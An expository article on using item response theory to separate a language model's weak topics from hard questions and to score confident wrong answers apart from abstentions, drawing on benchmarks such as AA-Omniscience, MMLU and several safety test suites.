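# Measuring where language models confabulate with psychometric item analysis

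## What separates a weak topic from a hard one

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next, and the text reads fluently whether or not it is true. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed confabulation among the risks of generative AI and defined it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". NIST attributed it to the way models predict text from the statistics of their training data, which often produces correct statements but sometimes produces false ones. Much of the danger comes from the confidence. In NIST's example, a doctor believes a model's faulty summary of a patient's records and makes the wrong diagnosis.

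"Hallucination" is the more common word, but researchers use it loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the papers on the subject at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish such errors from admissions of uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. The distinction matters because a confident error, unlike "I don't know", gives the reader no warning. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" only for errors that persist however the question is reworded. The broader sense also includes errors that rewording would fix.

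To find out how often a model confabulates, researchers give it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with rules for scoring the answers. Each question, together with its scoring rule, is an item. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a confabulation benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 items on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to admit ignorance rather than answer wrongly. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus 36%. But GPT-5 answered about half of all the questions wrongly, and Opus a little under a third, because Opus abstained more. Scores have since risen, and the best accuracy on the benchmark's leaderboard is 67%.

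Any such leaderboard summarizes a table, called a response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell is 1 if the model passed the item and 0 if it failed, though the choice of how to score abstentions also affects the results. The leaderboard reports only the average of each row, so it discards the information in the columns about how different models did on the same item.

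### Two readings of a low score

Suppose a model gets 37% of its law questions right and 58% of its medical ones. The model may be weak in law, or the law questions may be harder, in which case any model of similar overall ability would have done as badly. We can't tell which from this model's scores alone.

Subjects differ greatly in difficulty. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 items from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark that spans school and university subjects. In marketing, and in high-school government and politics, more than half of the models answered every item correctly. In high-school mathematics and abstract algebra, most items were too hard for more than half of them. A model with the same score in marketing and algebra would therefore be unusually strong in algebra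 or unusually weak in marketing, compared with the other models.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions in 17 domains, reports the average score of 33 models in each domain when they could use a search tool. The averages range from 4.86 in natural resources and licensing down to 4.11 in public personnel law, but the ranking of the models stays much the same from one domain to the next. This suggests that the lower scores come from the questions rather than from weaknesses in particular models. Narcotics law is another low-scoring domain, and part of the reason is known. In some cases the court applied law that the legislature has since repealed, so a model has to answer from the old text rather than from what it learned about the current code.

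A rough remedy is to compare models within each domain. Artificial Analysis does this with a colour chart whose scale runs, in each domain, from the lowest model score to the highest. This removes the effect of the domain's difficulty but not that of a model's general strength, so a strong model looks good nearly everywhere. Comparing a model's rank in a domain with its overall rank better accounts for general strength. Jackson and colleagues note that xAI's Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth of 36 models overall and seventh in science, engineering and mathematics, which suggests a relative strength there. But ranks don't measure the size of a difference, so a gap of nine places could reflect a large difference in knowledge or only a handful of answers.

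### One curve for models and questions

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the properties of items together, from the same response matrix. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, developed it for human examinations. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, give the two-parameter form for language models:

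P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Ability, θ (theta), is the model's estimated position on whatever trait the items measure. An item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing it, ignoring guessing, so both are on the same scale. They affect the chance of passing only through the difference between them. With discrimination a = 1, a model one unit above an item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time, and a model one unit below passes it 27% of the time.

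Discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. At a = 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty passes 88% of the time. At a = 0, strong and weak models do equally well, so the item provides no information about ability. Other versions of the formula drop a, or add parameters for lucky guesses and for slips by strong models.

θ, a and b can't be observed directly, so a program searches for the values that best fit the whole pattern of ones and zeros. Because the scale has no natural zero, the analyst usually first sets the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Items that few models pass get a high b, and models that pass items most others fail get a high θ. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) fitted the curve to 1,000 models on MMLU. Abilities ran from −2.02 to 3.14 and difficulties from −5.00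 to 7.12, so the benchmark contains some questions far too easy and others far too hard for any of the models. Hofmann and colleagues point out that plain accuracy gives every question equal weight.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model has θ = 1, estimated from its answers to a large mixed benchmark. It then answers 100 law items with b = 1.5 and 100 medical items with b = 0. All the items have a = 1, and the model never abstains, so each wrong answer is a confabulation.

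The formula gives the chance p of passing one item as 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or 0.378, in law and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.731, in medicine. The total score on 100 items varies by chance with a standard error of √(100 × p × (1 − p)), which is about 4.8 answers in law and 4.4 in medicine.

| Domain | Difficulty (b) | Expected right | Actually right | Shortfall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
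| Law | 1.5 | 38 | 37 | 0.2 |
| Medicine | 0 | 73 | 58 | 3.4 |

The model scores lower in law (37%) than in medicine (58%), but medicine is its weak subject according to the fitted curve. Its law score is almost exactly what a model of its ability should get on questions that hard, whereas chance alone would produce its shortfall in medicine less than once in a thousand tries. It answers medical questions like a model with an ability of θ = 0.32. Its domain deviation, the difference between its ability in one domain and its overall ability, is therefore −0.68 in medicine and close to zero in law.

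The conclusion that the model is weak on medicine depends on the discrimination and difficulty values used for the items. If the medical items had discriminated poorly, with a = 0.5, the curve would have predicted 62 right answers, and a score of 58 would have been unremarkable. A difficulty of 0.7 instead of 0 would also have removed the evidence of weakness.

A domain deviation is always relative to the model's other answers, so it also matters which items the analyst uses to estimate θ. If the analyst used only these 200, the poor medical answers would lower θ to about 0.64. The expected totals would then be about 30 in law and 65 in medicine, and the same model would seem to have a modest strength in law and a modest weakness in medicine.

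### What is left over after the curve

This curve has no term for weak topics. As Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, under the two-parameter form a model with a higher θ has a higher predicted chance of success on every item, whatever the item is about. A weak topic can therefore show up only as a departure from the prediction.

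Models with nearly equal totals can have different strengths. Luo and colleagues compare two variants of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The variants' totals differ by seven answers out of 5,761, but OpenBuddy is better at ordering adjectives and Smaug at logical deduction about three objects. A single model's pattern of answers can also be surprising. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a model that fails easy items but passes much harder ones, so its total is ordinary even though its pattern of answers is implausible.

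In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) measured such departures across 114 models. They fitted one overall ability per model, then froze the item parameters and estimated a separate ability for each model on each subset of the benchmarks. Reward models, which developers train to grade other models' answers, came out above their own average on human-preference benchmarks and below it on factual multiple-choice questions. These models typically deviated by 0.2 to 0.5 units, less than the medical weakness in the invented example.

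A departure may reflect a preference for an answer letter rather than a weakness in the topic. In the study by Luo and colleagues, two variants of Mistral 7B scored within four answers of each other on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. One did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. If most of the correct answers in a domain were A, a model's preference for A would look like knowledge of the subject.

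Psychometricians have long checked single questions for a similar effect called differential item functioning (DIF), a difference between groups in the chance of passing an item that remains after matching them on ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) looks for DIF in translated benchmarks. Because some languages are harder for models overall, it tests whether a particular question becomes harder than the language alone would explain. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) compares developers. If an item measures only the refusal of harmful requests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the same estimated ability to refuse should pass it equally often, but on several items they did not. A topic weakness is the same kind of difference, measured for one model instead of a group and across a whole domain instead of on a single question.

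### Test-takers that share ancestors

Most of the theory behind these methods dates from the 1950s and 1960s, and exams such as the Graduate Record Examination rely on it. Human tests usually have far more test-takers than questions. Xie and colleagues observe that the reverse is often true for language models. Their own data come from an unusually large collection, yet still have three items for every model.

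The more awkward difference is that exam candidates are independent of each other, provided they don't copy, while language models descend from one another. About 98% of the models in Xie and colleagues' data are community variants of a fairly small set of base models. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 models reduce to 50 combinations of base family and size.

Even models from different families tend to make errors on the same items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors coincide more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when both have high overall accuracy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

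An item's difficulty is estimated from the responses of the models tested, so a misconception that most of them share looks like a hard question in the response matrix. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when models missed an item, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If nearly all models had learned too little Colombian law, the fit would assign the law items a high difficulty (b) and would not identify any model as weak in law, although a Colombian lawyer might find the questions easy. The curve can distinguish a model's own weakness from what is hard for the models tested, but not a hard subject from a blind spot they share.

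### Three questions

The first step is to establish whether weak topics can be separated from hard ones at all. Models that do well in one subject mostly do well in the others. Across the 56 MMLU subjects in the study by Xie and colleagues, the median correlation between subject scores was 0.916. That leaves limited room for individual weaknesses, and faulty questions, answer formats and related models can all produce results that look like them.

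Developers replace models often, and a weakness in medicine is of little use as a warning if the next version does not have it. To check whether a weakness persists, researchers have to give both versions the same items more than once, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) did this for two pairs of successive models. Each model answered 2,000 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, ten times each.

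Separating weak topics from hard ones could help a deployer, an organisation that provides a model to its own users or staff, decide what to change. In the invented example, replacing the model with another of the same overall ability and no special weakness should raise the medical score from 58 to about 73 and leave the law score unchanged. For law, the deployer would need a stronger model or a lawyer to check the answers. Adjusting for question difficulty does not make the law answers safer, since 63 out of 100 were false.

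A deployer choosing between two models for legal work can simply give both the same law questions and compare the raw scores, because the difficulty is then the same for both. *NitiBench+* likewise advises readers who need one domain to look at the column for that domain. The fitted curve has to be shown useful for comparisons that these raw scores can't support, such as comparing one model's performance in law with its performance in medicine, or comparing two versions that answered different questions.

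## Uses of item response theory in language-model evaluation so far

Researchers have applied item response theory to language tasks since at least 2016, mostly to rank models or to get the same ranking from fewer questions. They have seldom used it to compare one model's performance across subjects. The focus on ranking affects which questions they keep, and they may drop questions that don't help rank models but could reveal a topic where a model is weak.

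### From rating questions to rating leaderboards

Early work estimated item difficulty from human answers. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016), Lalor, Wu and Yu objected to the assumption that all items in a test set are equally difficult and discriminate equally well. They collected a large number of human answers for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and fitted the item parameters to those answers. Such a scale measures difficulty for people, so a misconception that all language models share would appear as failure on easy questions.

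Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025) also used human data in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*. They gave several models eighth-grade mathematics items from TIMSS 2011, an international school test, and placed the models on the same scale as 56 human populations. The results differed from those of ordinary benchmark scoring. Most benchmarks have no such human sample; the human baseline for MMLU, for instance, came from crowd workers.

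In *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021), Vania, Htut and colleagues fitted the curves to the answers of 18 models to compare 29 datasets. Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO best separated the strongest models of the time, while SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank seemed saturated, meaning that strong models had little left to gain on them. Such results date quickly, and in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) Zhou, Huang and colleagues already list HellaSwag among the benchmarks that have become comparatively easy.

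In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, also from 2021, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues used estimates of model skill and item difficulty to examine how reliable a leaderboard's ranking is. They also used the fitted item response model to decide which examples people should annotate next and to find annotation errors.

### How much one answer reveals

If some items separate models better than others, a tester can save money by asking only those. Fisher information measures how much the answer to an item narrows the estimate of a model's ability. For the two-parameter curve it is

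I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance that a model of ability θ passes the item. The product P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance, and it approaches zero when success or failure is nearly certain. Discrimination counts twice over because the formula squares it. At its peak an item with a = 2 supplies 1 unit of information, as much as four items with a = 1 or sixteen with a = 0.5.

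Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty-five well-matched items with a = 2 give a standard error of 0.2. With a = 1, the same precision takes a hundred items.

Adaptive testing applies the formula one question at a time, using item parameters estimated from models that have already taken the whole benchmark. The program starts from a provisional ability estimate, usually the average of 0. It computes the information each unused item would supply at that ability, gives the model the most informative item, scores the answer and re-estimates the ability from all answers so far. It repeats these steps until it reaches a fixed number of items or a small enough standard error.

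The ability estimates for a hypothetical bank of four items are based on a normal distribution of abilities across models, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which stops a single answer from moving an estimate too far.

| Item | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | At θ = 0.52 | At θ = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | used | used |
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.50 | used |
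| D | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The program begins with B. The model passes, so its estimated ability rises to 0.52, and C becomes the most informative item left. The model fails C, the estimate drops to 0.31, and the program gives A next. D discriminates as sharply as B, but a model at this level has only a 3% chance of passing it, so a failure would add almost no information about the model's ability.

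Hofmann and colleagues used this procedure to track models during training. In one demonstration, they stopped each test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The same model needed around 20 items early in its training and over 80 midway through.

### Fewer questions for the same ranking

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, studied how few items are needed to estimate a model's full benchmark score. They took the published answers of 395 models, used three quarters of the models to choose items and tested the choice on the rest. To choose items, they fitted a version of the curve with several abilities per model, grouped items with similar parameters into clusters and kept one item from each, rather than picking the most informative items. They then estimated a new model's full score by combining its answers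 to those items with the curve's predictions for the remaining items. With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items, the estimate was off by about 2% on average, even when the test models were newer than the ones used to choose the items.

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built *metabench* from the answers of more than 5,000 models to 28,632 items in six benchmarks. Using fewer than 3% of the items, they reconstructed each benchmark's score with an average error of 1.24% and the total score with an error of 0.58%. A single common factor behind the six ability estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the total score. So few items are enough because the benchmarks overlap heavily.

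Hofmann and colleagues tested how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that targets the same capability, which is harder than reproducing results on the same benchmark. They fitted item response curves to the results of 102 models, then evaluated saved training checkpoints of six others. With ten random items and plain accuracy, the prediction missed by 20 ranks on average. Replacing accuracy with an ability estimate cut this to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively cut it further to 10.1. With 500 items, the three figures were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so adaptive selection made almost no difference. Adaptive selection helped more with noise. With 100 adaptively chosen items, scores varied between successive checkpoints a third as much as with random items, whereas the *tinyBenchmarks* subsets were noisier than random ones.

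Zhou and colleagues replaced the usual fitting procedure with a neural network, which they call PSN-IRT. It estimates one ability for each model and four properties for each item: difficulty, discrimination, a guessing rate and a ceiling on how often even very strong models succeed. Their data were the answers of 12 models to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They compared the resulting model rankings with a ranking from two websites where people vote on models' answers. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. With the weak models left out, tau was 0.24 for the full set of items and 0.90 for the 1,000 items with the highest Fisher information.

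That is a striking gain, but it rests on few models. With seven models, a tau of 0.90 means that 20 of the 21 pairs are in the same order, and the items were selected using answers from the same models that were ranked. A follow-up, *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), tried two versions of Fisher selection on a different target, ranking models on the full benchmark. Neither reliably beat random selection at any subset size. Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing items by discrimination alone. All the strong models got the same score on the 400 most discriminating items, and again on the top 1,000, because those items only separated strong models from weak ones.

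The best items also depend on which models' answers guide the selection. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a selection method that isn't based on IRT. When Qwen3 models both guided the selection and took the test, the subsets reproduced the full ranking with a tau of at least 0.966 on all six benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, tau fell to 0.753 when older Qwen2.5 models guided the selection. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models with unusual answer patterns, such as failing simple questions while passing complicated ones, and recommend refreshing the items regularly.

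### Short safety tests

Safety benchmarks are expensive to run because a person or another model often has to judge each answer. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the adaptive method of Hofmann and colleagues to six safety benchmarks, scoring a safe response as a pass. They repeatedly set aside ten models, fitted the curve to the others and checked how well a short test reproduced the ranking of the ten. The table shows how many items the adaptive test needed to reach a rank correlation of 0.90, and the correlation achieved with the same number of random items.

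| Benchmark | All items | Items in adaptive test | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTest | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 0.90 not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

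Using six prompts instead of 5,694 on AIR-Bench is a 99.9% reduction, but random selection did as well with about 50, so the practical choice is between six prompts and about fifty. On HarmBench, random items did just as well from the start, and on SafetyBench they did better, reaching 0.90 with about 556 items. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend the method for benchmarks that a tester will use on many models, since someone first has to run the whole benchmark on enough models to fit the curve. For a single evaluation, they advise running all the items.

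The fitted abilities also separate models whose raw scores are close together. On the Anthropic Red Team prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of that spread depends on very little evidence, because a model that scores 0.999 on 1,000 prompts has failed only one of them.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers more models, 192 of them, on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. Rivera, Shah and colleagues found that three abilities account for most of the differences between the models: refusal strictness, truthfulness and what they call contextual harm. They built a fixed 25-item test for each ability, using 75 items in total, under 2% of the suite. On models not used to select the items, the tests reproduced the model rankings for the three abilities with rank correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Random sets of 25 items reached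 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so selecting the items made a large difference only for truthfulness.

Here too, the advantage of adaptive selection shrank as the tests got longer. With 50 items each, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. Rivera and colleagues also warn that a short test that reproduces a benchmark has the same limits as the benchmark, and does not show that the benchmark predicts safe behaviour in deployment.

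### Do short tests lose the weak topics?

All these methods are designed to preserve a total score or a ranking. When an item reveals a topic-specific failure, some strong models fail it and some weaker models pass, so its results don't follow the general ranking. A fit with one ability per model will tend to give such an item a low discrimination, and therefore low Fisher information, which scales with the square of discrimination.

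A rough calculation shows the size of the penalty. Suppose the chance of passing an item depends on a model's ability in the item's domain, with a true discrimination of 2, and models' domain abilities deviate from their overall abilities with a standard deviation of 0.5. A fit that uses only overall ability treats those deviations as noise, which flattens the item's curve. The fitted discrimination falls to about 1.7, and the peak information falls by about a quarter. With a standard deviation of 1, the discrimination falls to about 1.3 and the information falls by about 60%. Land and Bikel typically found deviations of 0.2 to 0.5, which are closer to the milder case. But even a loss of a quarter can matter when a selection keeps only one item in fifty, and the loss is greatest in the domains where models differ most from their overall level, which are the domains a failure map should highlight.

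A benchmark can lose a whole subject and still rank models in nearly the same order. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes a search for the group of categories, out of 18, that best preserves the ranking of models that handle both images and text. The best group of eight leaves out visual reasoning, a category with 7,033 items, yet its ranking has a correlation of 0.962 with the ranking on all the data. The search dropped whole categories and did not use Fisher information, so it doesn't prove that IRT selection would also preserve the ranking while leaving out a subject. But it shows that a high rank correlation is poor evidence that a short test still covers every subject.

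Rivera and colleagues come closer to a direct test. Their dedicated truthfulness test recovered the ranking of models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with a correlation of 0.73. When they used the same number of items in one pooled test covering all eight benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.60. Some of that drop must come from asking fewer questions about truthfulness, and the comparison can't separate this effect from any bias in item selection.

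SafetyBench, which spans seven safety categories, may be another case. Using a fixed subset of 3,000 items, Spagliardi and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.82 when they chose items purely for information, and 0.91 when they required the items to cover all levels of difficulty. But they did not report results by category, and with only 29 models, 10 of them held out, poorly estimated item parameters could explain the lower correlation equally well.

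Selecting questions can also distort the level of the scores. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* includes a test on MMLU in which selecting questions by their information under a two-parameter model favoured those that models tend to answer correctly. Accuracy on the subset was about 8 percentage points too high, and about 10 for models not used to fit the item response model. A deployer who relied on the raw error rate from such a subset would underestimate how often the model confabulates.

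Maia Polo and colleagues tested their MMLU subset, chosen by clustering, on 40 models that developers had specialized in fields such as biology, finance and code. These models should have unusual strengths and weaknesses, but the error in their estimated total scores rose only slightly. However, an overestimate in one subject can cancel an underestimate in another when only the total is compared. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a subset of 2,088 texts, chosen by the same kind of clustering, that covers all four domains of the original benchmark fairly evenly. Several detectors scored higher on this subset than on the full benchmark. Clustering keeps a variety of items on purpose, so neither result is much evidence about methods that simply take the items with the most information.

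A more serious objection is that many items with low discrimination should be removed. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of their low-discrimination items had wrong answer keys. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 known labelling errors on average, while an adaptively selected set of the same size contained 0.01. *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a similar result for image-and-text benchmarks with low-quality questions added. Its adaptive method largely avoided these questions and recovered the original ranking with a correlation of 0.9 from 3% of the items. Faulty questions and questions that expose real topic weaknesses can both have low discrimination, and only further checks can tell them apart.

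Hofmann and colleagues also tried fitting several abilities per model, which might have preserved more of the differences between topics, but got worse results. They judged the fits by how well they predicted overall rank and how smooth the training curve was, so this is no reason to expect worse results when diagnosing by subject.

A very short test has too few questions per subject to reliably detect a weakness in one, however the questions are selected. A hundred questions spread over MMLU's 57 subjects leave fewer than two per subject on average. In the previous section's invented example, the model's shortfall in medicine was 3.4 standard errors with 100 medical questions. With ten questions and the same success rates, it would have been about one standard error, a difference that often occurs by chance.

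The argument is therefore plausible but untested. A proper test would estimate each model's domain deviations separately, using the full benchmark and the short version, and check whether the two sets of estimates agree. None of these studies reports such a test. Until someone runs one, a deployer who wants to know which domains a model fails in should use the full benchmark, or fix the number of questions for each domain before shortening it.

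Some studies use the curve for more than a total score. Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious during a test, in some runs only in the category of harm where the model was weakest. A statistic that measures how improbable a pattern of answers is, given the model's overall ability, flagged 90% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A fit with one ability can therefore detect a change confined to one category, though the statistic does not identify the category. The study also used 196 items from HarmBench, far more than the short tests contain. BenchMIRT, from the research institute Ai2, separates general reasoning from safety, which is still a much coarser division than one by subject.

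Most studies that apply IRT to language models rank the models or try to rank them more efficiently, and few identify the subjects in which a model is weak. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) looks for weak subjects without IRT, and also finds subjects that a benchmark barely covers. A failure map needs to distinguish the two, because when a subject has few questions, a model can look weaker or stronger than it is by chance.

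## Choosing the questions and scoring confabulation apart from ignorance

In the response matrices described so far, a model gets a 0 whether it invents an answer or admits ignorance, so the scores don't show which zeros are confabulations. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) asked 13 models short questions drawn from Wikipedia articles. Llama 3.1 8B answered 9% of them correctly and Qwen2.5 7B answered 13%. But Llama declined to answer 83% of the questions and got 8% wrong, while Qwen declined 14% and got 73% wrong. A deployer who chose Qwen for its slightly higher accuracy would get about nine times as many confabulations.

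To locate confabulation, a benchmark has to record abstentions separately, and its prompt has to make abstaining a sensible choice.

### Four grades of answer

AA-Omniscience selects its questions for difficulty and scores confabulation apart from ignorance. Jackson and colleagues used a program built on GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative publications and to rewrite or discard ambiguous ones. For instance, the program turned a vague question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law into one about a 2020 Privy Council case. Jackson and colleagues then tested models from several laboratories on the questions and used the results to keep the set difficult. Every answer is a short fact, such as a name, date or number, and the models have no search tool.

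Another model, the grader, compares each answer with the answer key. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, and the key is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader should mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues calculate two measures from the numbers of correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a) answers:

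Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and gives nothing for an abstention. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The table shows both measures for two invented models that were each asked 1,000 questions and gave no partial answers.

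| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 300 |
| Wrong | 480 | 140 |
| Abstained | 120 | 560 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 30% |
| Omniscience Index | −8 | 16 |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 55% | 32% |

Model A is more accurate than Model B but does worse on every other measure. Which model a deployer should prefer depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts w points, A scores 400 − 480w and B scores 300 − 140w, so B is better whenever w is above about 0.29. The index sets w at 1, and a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth of 36 models at launch. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that a later version might use 0.5.

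The hallucination rate rewards abstaining even more. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. This means it abstained or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it did not get right, but the rate does not measure how many it got right. The name is also confusing, because Bang and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given. Their rates for models A and B would be 55% and 32%.

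Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, calls the index a net score. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. These figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or around two-thirds of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered only about 5% wrongly, but it also got fewer right, about 59%. The best current models therefore show a milder version of the invented contrast between A and B.

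### Two traits in place of one

A model may have a high rate of wrong answers in law because the questions are hard, because its knowledge is weak, or because it is readier to answer when it doesn't know. The index and the hallucination rate can't separate these causes.

Psychometricians have a suitable tool in the item response tree, or IRTree, which treats a response as the result of several yes-or-no steps. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) cites two papers from 2012, one by De Boeck and Partchev and one by Böckenholt, among the early examples. Each step has its own curve, with its own trait for the test-taker and its own item parameters. A factual benchmark needs two steps, whether the model answers and whether the answer is right:

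P(answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a₁(η − b₁)))

P(right given answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a₂(θ − b₂)))

P(confabulate) = P(answer) × (1 − P(right given answer))

The new trait, η (eta), is the model's willingness to answer, and b₁ is high for questions on which models tend to abstain. To fit the tree, an analyst splits the response matrix into two tables. The first has a 1 where the model answered and a 0 where it abstained. The second has a 1 for a right answer, a 0 for a wrong one and a blank for an abstention. *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) calls the entries in these tables pseudo-items. The analyst must decide whether to count partially correct answers as right, wrong or blank. The program then fits both tables together and can let the two traits correlate, as *A psychometric modeling approach to fuzzy rating data* (2021) does for a tree whose first step is whether a rater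 is uncertain.

Suppose all 1,000 questions in the example were alike, with a = 1 and b = 0 at both steps. Model A answered 88% of them, which gives η = 1.99, and got 45% of its answers right, which gives θ = −0.18. Model B answered 44%, which gives η = −0.24, and got 68% of its answers right, which gives θ = 0.76. Multiplying the share of questions each model answered by the share of those answers that were wrong gives back the share of questions on which it confabulated, 48% for Model A and 14% for Model B.

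B has the higher θ even though it got fewer questions right, because the second step covers only the questions a model answered. A model that can partly predict its own accuracy will answer the questions that are easy for it. If B had answered the other 560 questions and got just 100 of them right, it would have matched A's 400 right answers. The θ in this tree therefore measures accuracy when answering, not knowledge. To measure knowledge, a tester could run the questions a second time with a prompt that forbids abstaining and estimate ability from those answers, though this doubles the number of responses to collect.

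A simpler alternative is to put the three outcomes on one scale, with wrong answers at the bottom, abstentions in the middle and right answers at the top. The Omniscience Index scores them −1, 0 and 1. But models don't reliably move from confabulating to abstaining to answering correctly as they become more able, as a single scale implies. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, higher accuracy did not bring better abstention. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models are more accurate but not consistently less prone to hallucinate.

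Results for two models in *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) show that a model's tendency to confabulate can vary separately from its knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the subject of the question adequately in 38.8% of cases. Llama abstained on 31.2% of questions and described something else on 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on only 2.5% and described something else on 58.7%. A one-trait scale would rank Llama as more able, although its advantage comes entirely from declining to answer.

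People show the same mixture of skill and caution. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) fits a tree model to the decisions of forensic examiners, who can call a sample inconclusive or of no value instead of reaching a conclusion. The tree model fitted the data better than the competing models. Educational testers use related models for skipped exam questions, treating the tendency to skip as a second trait.

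No published study appears to have fitted the two-trait tree to language models' factual answers. The nearest is *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), which fits one curve to whether a model refuses a question and then models the bias in the answers it gives. But it uses the same trait, ideological bias, at both steps. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models abstention, the equivalent of the first step, with a logistic curve that depends on the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) fits a relative of the tree to the probabilities that models give to each option in multiple-choice questions, so it can show which models favour which wrong answers. Nobody has shown that the tree locates confabulations better than simple counts do, though it suits the problem well in theory.

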